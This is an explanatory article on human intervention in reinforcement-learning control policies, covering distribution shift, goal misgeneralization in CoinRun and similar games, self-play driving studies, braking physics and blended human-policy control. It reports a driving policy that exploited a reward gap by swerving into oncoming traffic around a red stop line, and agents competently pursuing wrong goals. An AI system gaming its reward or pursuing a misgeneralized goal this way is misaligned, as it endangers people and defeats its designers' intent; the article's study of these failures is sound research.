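# Human intervention in reinforcement-learning control policies under distribution shift

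## Learned control policies and what an operator can change

A control policy is a rule that turns each observation a machine receives into an action. In a car, it might turn readings of the road into a steering angle and a throttle setting. For decades engineers wrote such rules by hand. Reinforcement learning lets a computer learn the rule by trial and error instead. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set during training rather than chosen by a person. Such a policy can drive a car or make a robot walk well in the situations it was trained on, but fail in others that look only slightly different to a person.

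Retraining can repair some of these failures, but it takes time, and the machine may already be heading for an obstacle. A person who is watching can intervene more quickly. An intervention is anything a person does to change what a running policy does, from pressing the brake to overwriting a number inside the network.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. The environment (everything outside the controller) supplies an observation, and the policy turns it into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. A complete run of these steps is an episode. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls over.

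Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At the start of training, the policy's outputs are close to arbitrary. A learning algorithm runs the policy, records which actions led to which rewards, and adjusts the parameters to make actions with a high return more likely. It repeats this process, often for hundreds of thousands of steps.

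A learner that has to crash to learn not to crash cannot train on public roads. It can instead gain experience from a physical machine, logged data or simulation (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025), and driving research relies mostly on simulation. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator built for this purpose. It assembles road maps at random from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, adds traffic that follows fixed driving rules, and runs at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

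The learner in MetaDrive controls one car and has to bring it to a destination. Its observation has three parts:

- 240 distance readings taken around the car, each a number from 0 to 1 for how far away the nearest obstacle lies in one direction, up to 50 metres;
- the car's own state, including its speed, its heading, its wheel angle and its distance to the left and right edges of the road;
- the relative positions of the next checkpoints on the route, which lie about 50 metres apart.

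The default input has 259 numbers, including some details of the road's direction and curvature, according to *Observation*, a page of MetaDrive's documentation. A distance reading doesn't identify the object detected, so a traffic cone and the bumper of a moving car can produce the same value. A single set of readings also shows where other cars are but not how fast they are moving. At the car's top speed of 80 km/h, a stationary object comes into range only about two and a quarter seconds before the car reaches it.

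The action is two numbers between −1 and 1. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, the simulator multiplies the first by the maximum wheel angle. The second works as throttle when positive and as brake when negative, so the car can never accelerate and brake at once.

The reward for each step is

R = c₁(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + c₂(vₜ / vₘₐₓ) + R_term

Here dₜ − dₜ₋₁ is the distance the car has moved forward along its lane since the last step, vₜ is its speed and vₘₐₓ is 80 km/h. Li and colleagues set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.1. The last term is zero until the episode ends, when it replaces the other two. It is +10 if the car reaches its destination and −5 if it crashes or leaves the road.

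ALF, a reinforcement-learning library, loads MetaDrive with one action every 0.1 seconds. At that rate, a car at top speed covers about 2.2 metres and earns about 2.3 points per step, so the crash penalty equals the reward for roughly a fifth of a second of fast driving. A crash loses the car more reward by ending the episode, because it can no longer earn anything for the rest of the road. The formula has no term that rewards keeping a safe following distance or slowing down when the way ahead is unclear. A policy learns these habits only to the extent that driving without them lowers its reward on the training roads.

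Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, used a variant of the task that removes part of that pressure. When the car hits a vehicle or an obstacle, it keeps driving, and the collision adds 1 to a separate safety count called the cost.

### Four ways for the world to differ from training

A policy's training distribution is the range of situations that occurred in training and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that occur in use and those that occurred in training. A situation is out-of-distribution if it occurred very rarely or never in training.

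Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define a shift as a difference between two conditions in the joint probability of everything in one step of the loop (state, observation, action, next state and reward), given the same policy parameters. Some mechanism that generates the steps must then have changed, so new observations alone are not a shift. In their illustration, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations, but a shift occurs only if the obstacles begin to jump two cells. Similarly, a policy can meet new traffic all day without a shift until it reaches a town where drivers brake later.

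Wibowo and colleagues sort shifts by what changed: the starting state, the sensing, how the policy runs on its hardware, the dynamics of the environment, or the reward. A rougher division into four types is more useful to a person watching a car, because each type calls for different help.

The car may encounter a scene that was absent from training. A policy trained on straights and curves may come to a roundabout, or one trained on clear roads may encounter a broken-down vehicle in its lane. In the second case the distance readings are accurate, but whatever was ahead of the car in training eventually moved, so the policy had no chance to learn that it might not.

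Other drivers' behaviour can also change while the road stays the same. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) gives an example in which a car must merge into a line of four others. If the first two drivers are aggressive and the last two conservative, the car should let two pass and merge ahead of the third. If the third driver is also aggressive, it should merge ahead of the fourth. Both cases start with the same geometry and differ in how the other drivers react.

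When the physical dynamics change, the same action can have a different effect. In a demonstration in MetaDrive's *Environments*, the same driver takes the same empty curve twice. The car arrives with wheel friction set to 1.2 but slides off the road with it set to 0.1. The driver is a hand-written rule, but a learned policy can fail in the same way if its commands no longer suit the car.

In the last kind of shift, a cue that matched the goal in training no longer does. Suppose every training route happened to take the right-hand exit. A policy could then collect full reward by always keeping right and ignoring the checkpoints. On a route that goes left, it would drive smoothly, avoid every car and arrive at the wrong place. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In the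 scheme of Wibowo and colleagues, this would probably count as a changed starting state, since the simulator sets the map and route at the outset, but it poses a different problem for an operator because the car shows no sign of struggling.

A drop in performance under any of these shifts may be partly due to difficulty, since unfamiliar situations are often harder as well. A slippery curve, for example, is hard for any driver. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) compares racing policies against opponents with familiar and unfamiliar driving behaviour, but leaves out overtaking because an unfamiliar opponent may be faster. A policy that copes with one kind of shift, such as unfamiliar maps, may still fail under another, such as ice.

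### Where a person can act

A running policy offers four places to intervene, and they differ in how much of the driving stays with the network.

An operator can change the policy's input. In MetaDrive the observation includes the checkpoints, so an operator can send the car down another road by changing a few numbers while the policy keeps controlling the wheel and the pedals. Some policies take richer instructions. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one trained network controls the simulated traffic and drives aggressively, normally or cautiously depending on the reward settings it receives. An input works only if the policy learned to use it during training. The MetaDrive car's observation has 259 numbers, none of which can indicate that a particular cone will not move. Adding such an input means redesigning the observation, the reward and the training process, which Li and colleagues,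 in the Policy Dissection paper, consider the main drawback of policies that take goals as input.

The hidden units lie between the network's input and output. Each computes one number, called its activation. The standard driving network in the Policy Dissection paper has two layers of 256 hidden units. A person can overwrite one or more activations and let the network finish its computation, so that the network itself produces a different action. In the paper's MetaDrive experiments, this made the car brake and change lanes. The method needs no new input or retraining, but someone must first find out which units do what.

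The most familiar place to intervene is the policy's output. In an override, the operator replaces the policy's action with their own, as when a MetaDrive user presses a key and takes over with a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. The operator must be able to drive but needs no knowledge of the network.

The last option is the power switch. It requires the least of the operator, who only needs to know that the current action is wrong, not which action would be right. But it also sacrifices the most, because cutting the power ends the task. Nor is it always safe, since a car at speed keeps rolling and a walking robot may fall.

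### The gate

A single formula covers overrides of every strength:

action = g × (human action) + (1 − g) × (policy action)

The gate is the rule or person that decides, moment by moment, whether the policy or the operator is in control, and g is that decision written as a number. If g can only be 0 or 1, control switches between the policy at 0 and the operator at 1. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) write an established method for correcting robots in this form, with g equal to 1 whenever the operator chooses to step in. The handback occurs when g returns to 0, and the policy then has to continue from wherever the operator left the machine.

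Values between 0 and 1 blend the two commands. For a remote-controlled robot, *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a constant 0.5, so that operator and robot contribute equally. Other systems vary the weight as they go. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) the robot's share rises with its confidence about what the user wants, up to a ceiling of 0.8, which leaves the person at least a fifth of the command. (That paper, like *BlenDAgger*, attaches its weight to the machine and not to the human, so a published value of 0.8 can mean opposite things.)

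Blending the policy's action with the operator's can cause a collision that either action alone might have avoided. Suppose a MetaDrive car is approaching a broken-down vehicle. The policy's action is (0.5, 0.4), which turns the wheel half left with moderate throttle. The operator wants to pass on the right and brake hard, which is (−0.5, −0.8). With g at 0.5, the car receives (0, −0.2), so it brakes lightly and drives straight at the obstacle. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the formula looks simple but the weight is hard to choose, because it depends on the task, the user's skill and intentions, and how uncertain the policy is. The weight can also differ between parts of the action. Smith and colleagues compute separate weights for a robot arm's horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. In a car, g could be 1 for the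 pedals and 0 for the wheel, so that the person brakes while the policy keeps the car in its lane.

Changing the input or the hidden units leaves g at 0 and alters the policy action itself. Steering a policy means influencing it in this way, so that it produces a different action of its own. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) makes a similar distinction between blending, which combines the human and machine signals in parallel, and giving the policy the human's signal as an input, which puts them in series, with only the policy's output reaching the robot.

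### In use and in training

People also intervene while a policy is still learning. In the method that Smith and colleagues build on, a person corrects the robot during trial runs, and the system stores the corrections and uses them to retrain the policy, in the hope that the robot will later work without human help. Intervention during deployment acts on a frozen policy, whose learned parameters don't change. The operator may keep the car from hitting the broken-down vehicle, but the policy will head for it again if it gets the same readings. The main subject here is intervention during deployment, and training is discussed where an override produces something the policy can learn from.

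## Why narrow training fails in new situations

The failures begin with the way training changes a policy. After each batch of practice, a typical learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters roughly in proportion to a sum over the steps in that batch:

change in parameters ∝ Σ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action the policy took, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigned to that action. ∇log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better the action turned out than the algorithm's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in that situation and those with a negative advantage less likely.

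The sum covers only steps that happened in training. A situation that never arose adds nothing to it, and one that arose once in 10,000 steps adds one term among 10,000. The network still produces an action in an unfamiliar situation, because its arithmetic works on any set of numbers, but that action is a by-product of what it learned in other situations and was never tested in training. The action may still be a good one. For example, a policy that learned to brake behind slow cars may also brake behind a broken-down one.

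A policy can also ignore objects that never affected its reward, even if they were in view throughout training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where lines on the road mark where a car may have to stop or give way. The policy's observation included these lines, but the reward had no term for them. The researchers then set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with such a line would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid other cars at junctions but had apparently learned nothing about the lines.

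### Failures of capability and failures of goal

In a new situation, a policy may stop doing anything useful and crash, get stuck or move aimlessly, which is a failure of capability. It may also remain skilful but do the wrong thing, which is a failure of goal, or goal misgeneralization.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. A second, scripted player visited them in the right order, so the agent could succeed by following it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the scripted player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another,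 even though it could observe the reward it received and so had the information it needed to change course. The stuck agent did much less harm, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, while the competent follower ended far below zero.

The definition used by Shah and colleagues doesn't require a goal to exist anywhere inside the network. It asks whether the policy could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning, and whether its behaviour fits some other task instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a numerical test. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy took:

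p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

One test for goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities of the path a policy took. The first assumes the policy was pursuing one of the possible goals, and the second assumes it was following some arbitrary rule without a goal. The weights η measure how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

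The sums are impossible to compute in anything as complicated as traffic, so a person watching a car has to judge by eye which failure is happening. The judgement matters because a car that can't handle an icy curve needs somebody to drive it, while one that drives well towards the wrong exit might only need a corrected destination.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, an arcade-style game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. In the 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and crossed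 the level, but generally ran past the coin to the end.

The reward was correct, and the training levels varied greatly in layout, but never in a way that separated "get the coin" from "go right". Both rules earned the same reward on every level, so the total reward over training did not favor the first. Langosco and colleagues expect a network in this case to learn whichever rule is easier, and running right appears to be easier to learn than finding a coin.

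The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. Even the agent that had never seen a displaced coin missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin must have had some influence. The 2% result is encouraging because it suggests that a policy may need little variety in training. But the researchers already knew which feature to vary, and a designer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always on the right won't think of moving it.

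Variety in training helps less when it only loosens the pattern. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers spread the cheese over a progressively larger area around that corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, whereas running right can clearly be the wrong move when a coin is placed anywhere in a level.

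The CoinRun agent was trained with a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from each situation and provides the baseline for the advantage in the formula above. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised the estimate sharply. They then made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, whereas the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. An operator relying on the critic to warn of failure would have seen its estimate rise as the agent left the coin behind.

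A cue can mislead an agent even if it matches the goal only imperfectly. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more reward. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

A policy can also cause the shift by succeeding. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone,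 behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

### How variety helps in driving

The obvious remedy is to train on more situations. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive by training policies on different numbers of randomly generated scenes and evaluating them on new ones. A policy trained on a single scene did much worse on the test scenes than on the one it had trained on. As the number of training scenes grew, the share of test trips that reached the destination rose, while crashes and departures from the road fell sharply. With enough scenes, the gap between training and test performance closed.

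Li and colleagues also tested these policies on 100 scenes that the driverless-car company Waymo had recorded on real roads. Training on more synthetic scenes did not improve performance there, but replacing some synthetic scenes with recorded ones did, even with the total number of training scenes kept at 100. As in CoinRun, the added scenes helped only if they varied in the respects that changed in the test.

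The policies in these early experiments still failed often. In the version of the task with cones and broken-down vehicles on the road, the most successful policy reached its destination in 80% of trips on unfamiliar maps, with an average collision cost of 3.4 per trip. A person supervising it would have had to step in on a typical drive.

By 2026, researchers could train on far more experience through self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars in the simulation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) took road layouts and starting positions from nine-second Waymo recordings. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy was driving towards it. As the number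 of training scenes rose from 10 to 50,000, the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 14% to between 0.5% and 1%. Against traffic that replayed the paths of human drivers, the collision rate fell from 25.2% to about 2%.

These percentages are per nine-second scene. An hour contains 400 such scenes, so a 2% collision rate would mean about eight collisions an hour. This overstates the danger on a real road, because the replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does, while human drivers brake and swerve. Even so, a policy that gets through 98% of scenes without a collision is nowhere near ready to drive unattended.

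From a pool of 10,000 scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 in which the car's path crossed those of other road users most often. The table gives the at-fault collision rate in these scenes, with the other traffic replayed from human recordings. The right-hand column shows the rate for policies that were penalized in training for straying too far from a second network, which imitated 30 minutes of human driving.

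| Training scenes | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Training on 10,000 scenes instead of 10 cuts collisions by more than 90%. Another fivefold increase doesn't reduce them, and the small rise in the last row is within the margin of error. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the recordings limit further improvement, because most contain little interaction between cars, so the policy only occasionally practises a difficult encounter.

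The human data corrects the policies' driving style, which extra scenes do not. The reward didn't specify how to drive, and discounting favours reaching the goal early, so the policies trained by self-play alone drove very fast and through narrow gaps. They finished a scene in 38 steps on average, against 64 for policies trained with the human data. Their crashes were also more severe, with 23.3% of their at-fault collisions changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for the others.

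If ordinary scenes contain too few difficult encounters, training can deliberately create more. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave half the cars in each episode an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain. The other half drove normally and had to handle the situations this created. They measured uncertainty by running the network five times with random parts switched off and calculating how much the outputs differed. Their results, from October 2026, compare this method with ordinary self-play on 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes and on two other datasets that neither policy had trained on.

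| Test scenes | Score, ordinary | Score, new method | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The new method scores higher on all three datasets, most clearly on the two unfamiliar ones, but the collision rates barely change. The paper defines the score as the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision. The nuPlan figures can't fit that definition, since a policy that collides in 9.5% of runs can't complete 99% of them without a collision. The score and the collision rate must therefore measure different things, and the collision rate is more relevant to whether a person can stop watching. On nuPlan and Argoverse 2, the surrounding cars again replay recorded paths, which raises the collision rate for every method.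 The added difficulty seems to have helped the policy finish more trips, but not to have made it noticeably less likely to hit something.

### Whether broad training makes intervention rare

One view is that a developer who keeps widening the training distribution will eventually leave the operator with almost nothing to do. The best case for this view comes from *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, Applied Intuition, July 2026). *TerraZero* used only the road layouts from recorded data, and a simulator filled them with construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalking pedestrians and badly coordinated traffic lights, in new combinations each episode. The policy learned entirely by self-play in this traffic. It scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard set of routine city scenes, the highest of any planner in the comparison. On 80 rare and awkward scenes it scored 70.87, while the best earlier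 planner, a set of hand-written rules, scored 63.66. In a separate transfer test, policies trained on different cities and datasets scored about equally well on any given target, so the source of the maps hardly mattered.

The 70.87 combines safety with progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, so it doesn't mean that the car crashed in 29% of the scenes. On a larger set of 335 rare scenes, the lowest component was progress along the route, at 67.1. The component for avoiding at-fault collisions was 95.5, compared with 99.02 on the routine scenes. If each lost point means an at-fault collision in 1% of scenes, the car caused a collision in about one routine scene in 100 and one rare scene in 22. More often, the car stayed safe but didn't get past the obstruction, which leaves an operator time to think.

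Wu and colleagues point out that the rare scenes resemble situations the policy had already practised. The scenes were therefore largely inside its training distribution, even though they would be out-of-distribution for a policy trained on ordinary recordings. Broad training greatly widened that distribution, but the result provides little evidence about how the policy behaves outside it, which limits how far the result supports the broader claim.

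Some failures are unrelated to how many situations a policy has seen. When Sisask and colleagues tested their Tartu policies in CARLA, another driving simulator, in August 2026, the cars often broke the rules at traffic lights and stop signs. The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and estimated that in about 16% the policy was exploiting a gap in its reward. Training had penalized a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. The policy scored well because its reward was flawed, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it. Training on more maps would not close this gap, because the policy could drive around the stop line at the new junctions too.

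The other 84% or so came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule and the training reward. The reward penalized only touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Similarly, only 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations were dangerous. In 62%, there was no other vehicle the car needed to deal with, and in another 24%, the car stopped for traffic but in the wrong place. The raw count of violations therefore exaggerates how often a person would have to brake, though rolling through a stop sign is still illegal when there is no traffic.

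Insufficient variety in training did cause some of the trouble. The policies sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete, probably because Tartu has few turns like it. They also made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless training randomly altered the car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, committed very few red-light violations with what seems to have been a similar reward. Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and can't explain the difference in violations, so scale may fix more than their results suggest. A developer can also repair a reward once someone has found the gap, for instance by penalizing any car that runs a red light. Wu and colleagues penalize red-light and stop-sign violations, but Marvi and colleagues left traffic rules out of their reward and report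 that their policy doesn't reliably follow them.

Rare events are harder to deal with, because a simulator can only produce the kinds of event that someone has programmed. Wu and colleagues wrote generators for cones, debris, collisions and pedestrians, so their policy can practise those as often as they like. Marvi and colleagues trained cars to confuse nearby vehicles. These cars find difficult situations by themselves, but only ones that driving can create, which excludes flooded roads and fallen power lines. The remaining failures are also unevenly spread. When Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 test drives by the policy's uncertainty, 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth ended in a collision, a departure from the road or an unfinished trip, against 14.96% of the most uncertain tenth. A policy with a low average failure rate can therefore drive for a long time without human intervention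 and then meet situations in which it fails about one time in seven.

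## Overriding the action: braking, takeover and blended control

An operator who sees one of these failures coming can override the policy by taking control, issuing commands until the danger has passed, and then handing control back.

In many systems, the operator takes over by moving the controls. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let people use a gamepad to correct a robot arm run by a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The software checked the gamepad 15 to 20 times a second and counted any command above a tiny threshold as an intervention. The policy resumed as soon as the operator let go.

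This makes it quick to intervene, but an operator can't hold the robot still by releasing the stick, because that returns control to the policy. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with a landing game and gave players an extra key that meant "do nothing". Zhou and colleagues made an exception for the gripper. After the operator opened or closed it on the physical robot, the policy couldn't reverse the change for five seconds, so the robot was less likely to drop an object the operator had just picked up.

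### Braking from 80 km/h

The simplest override is an emergency stop. Suppose a policy is driving at 80 km/h, the MetaDrive car's top speed, when a broken-down vehicle comes into view 50 m ahead. The operator applies full braking, and the car needs

stopping distance = vt + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed (22.2 metres per second), t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. At an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s² (a hard stop on a dry road), braking alone takes about 35 m. A half-second delay raises the total to 46 m, and the car still stops in time. With a one-second delay the total is 57 m, and the car hits the vehicle at about 37 km/h.

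The table shows the same calculation for roads with less grip. The delay includes the operator's reaction time and, for a remote operator, the lag in the video and control link.

| Deceleration | No delay | Half a second | One second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (dry) | stops after 35 m | stops after 46 m | hits at 37 km/h |
| 3.5 m/s² (half the grip) | hits at 43 km/h | hits at 54 km/h | hits at 62 km/h |
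| 1 m/s² (ice) | hits at 71 km/h | hits at 73 km/h | hits at 75 km/h |

On the dry road, whether the car crashes depends on how quickly the operator reacts. With half the grip, the car crashes even if the operator reacts instantly, and on ice the delay hardly matters because the brakes slow the car so little in 50 m. Only driving more slowly beforehand would have helped much. On the dry road at 60 km/h, for example, the car would stop in under 37 m even with a one-second delay.

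Braking late is still worthwhile because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. At 37 km/h, the car has about a fifth of the energy it had at 80 km/h. Even after a delay of 1.5 seconds, braking on the dry road cuts the energy by nearly half. But a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so small delays near the limit raise the impact speed considerably. The operator on the dry road can wait about 0.66 seconds before braking and still stop in time, but waiting a tenth of a second longer means hitting the vehicle at 20 km/h.

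### Why stopping is often not enough

Braking can stop the car behind the broken-down vehicle, but it doesn't get the car past the blocked lane, and the drivers behind it have to stop too. Getting past an obstruction was already the weak point of the policy trained by Wu and colleagues.

Steering around the obstacle may even take less road than stopping. In an idealized calculation, a car moves 3.5 m sideways, about one lane, by accelerating sideways at 7 m/s² and then at the same rate in the opposite direction to straighten out. At 80 km/h, this takes 1.4 seconds and about 31 m of road, while braking takes 35 m. With half the grip, steering takes 44 m and braking about 71 m. An operator who reacted almost instantly could then avoid a crash that braking would not prevent. A real car needs more room because it takes time to respond to the wheel, and if it is already using all its grip to brake,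 it has none left for turning.

A lane change also requires more of the operator, who has to check that the next lane is free, including behind the car, and turn the wheel one way and then the other at the right moments. At one action every 0.1 seconds, even the idealized manoeuvre takes 14 commands in the right order, whereas an emergency stop is one command held down. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) presents a system that relieves the driver of this work. It chooses between the human's plan and the driving policy's, and if it selects the human's, carries it out with ready-made manoeuvres such as slowing down or changing lanes.

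By the time an operator intervenes, the policy may already have made a crash unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) tested driving policies in five simulated scenes where a slight change in another car's speed can call for the opposite action. In one, a car ahead stopped abruptly, and in another, an oncoming car cut into the lane. They trained one policy to imitate aggressive driving and another to imitate timid driving, then used reinforcement learning to train a third to switch between the two. When the car ahead stopped, the car under the aggressive policy was already going too fast for braking to help. Under the switching policy, the car drove aggressively on clear road and timidly as it approached the other car.

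In 100 test runs per scene in the more realistic of two simulators, the switching policy crashed about as rarely as the timid one and finished sooner. A policy trained on a mixture of aggressive and timid driving learned a compromise and failed in several scenes. Cao and colleagues also gave a simple example where switching at random does worse than staying with either style, so the benefit depends on switching at the right time. Their test scenes were versions of the five used in training, so the results don't show whether the policy would switch correctly in an unfamiliar scene. They do suggest that switching to cautious driving early can prevent crashes that braking late cannot.

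Unlike a stationary car, a robot stopped halfway through a flip is unstable. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained a simulated humanoid to do a front flip and gave it an abort policy that tries to land on its feet and a protective-fall policy that shields its head and hands. They tested each policy at four times the normal level of random variation. The flip policy succeeded in only 15% of runs, and the robot's head hit the ground in 62%. Head contact fell to 17% with the abort policy and 4% with the protective fall. The abort policy left the robot upright in 62% of runs, while the protective fall does not try to keep it standing. When an operator requests a stop, the system picks the least drastic option that it predicts will work from the robot's current position.

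Overriding only part of an unstable robot can also make it fall. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a walking policy trained with the robot's arms held fixed. When something other than the policy held one arm out sideways, the robot's tilt roughly quadrupled within two seconds and it fell. The policy controlled the legs throughout, but the override put extra weight on one side, which loaded a hip joint that was already under the most strain in walking.

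For a robot arm fixed to a table, the danger is to whatever the gripper is holding. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains policies to hold still when a stop response takes over. With the original policies, the object ended up an average of 28.7 cm from where it had been at the takeover. After training, the distance was 4.8 cm on one set of tasks and 3.2 cm on another when the stop came partway through the task.

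### Full takeover and blending

If a stop isn't enough, the operator can take over completely or blend their commands with the policy's. Zhou and colleagues compared these options in a study with 14 people, 13 of whom also used the physical robot. The tasks included putting cups on plates, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, and they were changed to take the policy outside its training distribution. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

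| | Policy alone | Person alone | Full takeover | Equal blend | Agreement-based blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Physical robot | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |

On the physical robot, each way of sharing control did far better than the policy or the person alone, and people had to intervene for less than half the time. The policy could still move and grasp well, but often needed help to reach the right object. People did badly by themselves partly because they were working through a webcam with a 50-second limit.

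Sharing control with the policy mainly saves practised operators time and effort. On ten altered tasks in simulation, an expert alone succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, the policy alone in 15.0%, and the two together in 92.6% to 97.4%, depending on the method. When sharing control, the expert had to give input on at most 30% of steps, and successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46. However, a highly experienced user with quadriplegia who tried the system at home preferred full manual control and found it less work than any of the shared methods on the physical robot.

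The equal blend sets g, the human's share of the command, to 0.5 whenever the person acts. In simulation it succeeded no more often than the person alone, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the policy's. Two equal and opposite commands cancel out, so the arm barely moves however hard the operator pushes. The agreement-based blend avoids this by changing g with the angle θ between the two commands:

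g = 1 / (1 + e^(6 cos θ))

When the operator's and policy's commands point the same way, g is about 0.002 and the policy has almost full control. It rises to 0.5 when the commands are at right angles, and to about 0.998 when they point in opposite directions, which gives the operator almost full control.

This rule would prevent the collision in the earlier blending example, where the policy turned left with moderate throttle and the operator turned right and braked hard. These commands are nearly opposite, so g would be above 0.99 and the car would follow the operator. But suppose the operator wants to pass on the right without slowing down, and both commands have a throttle of 0.8, so the actions are (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.8). Because the throttle values match, the commands count as similar, g falls to about 0.07, and the car turns left against the operator's command. A designer could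 avoid this by comparing the wheel and the pedals separately. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their arm, which may hit an obstacle if the policy goes round it one way and the operator pushes at right angles to that path.

Full takeover can't fail in this way because the policy doesn't contribute to the command. It had the highest success rate on the physical robot, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether its lead over the two blends could be due to chance. But the operator loses the policy's help when the situation is difficult, which could matter a great deal when a vehicle is skidding, though it matters little when stacking cups.

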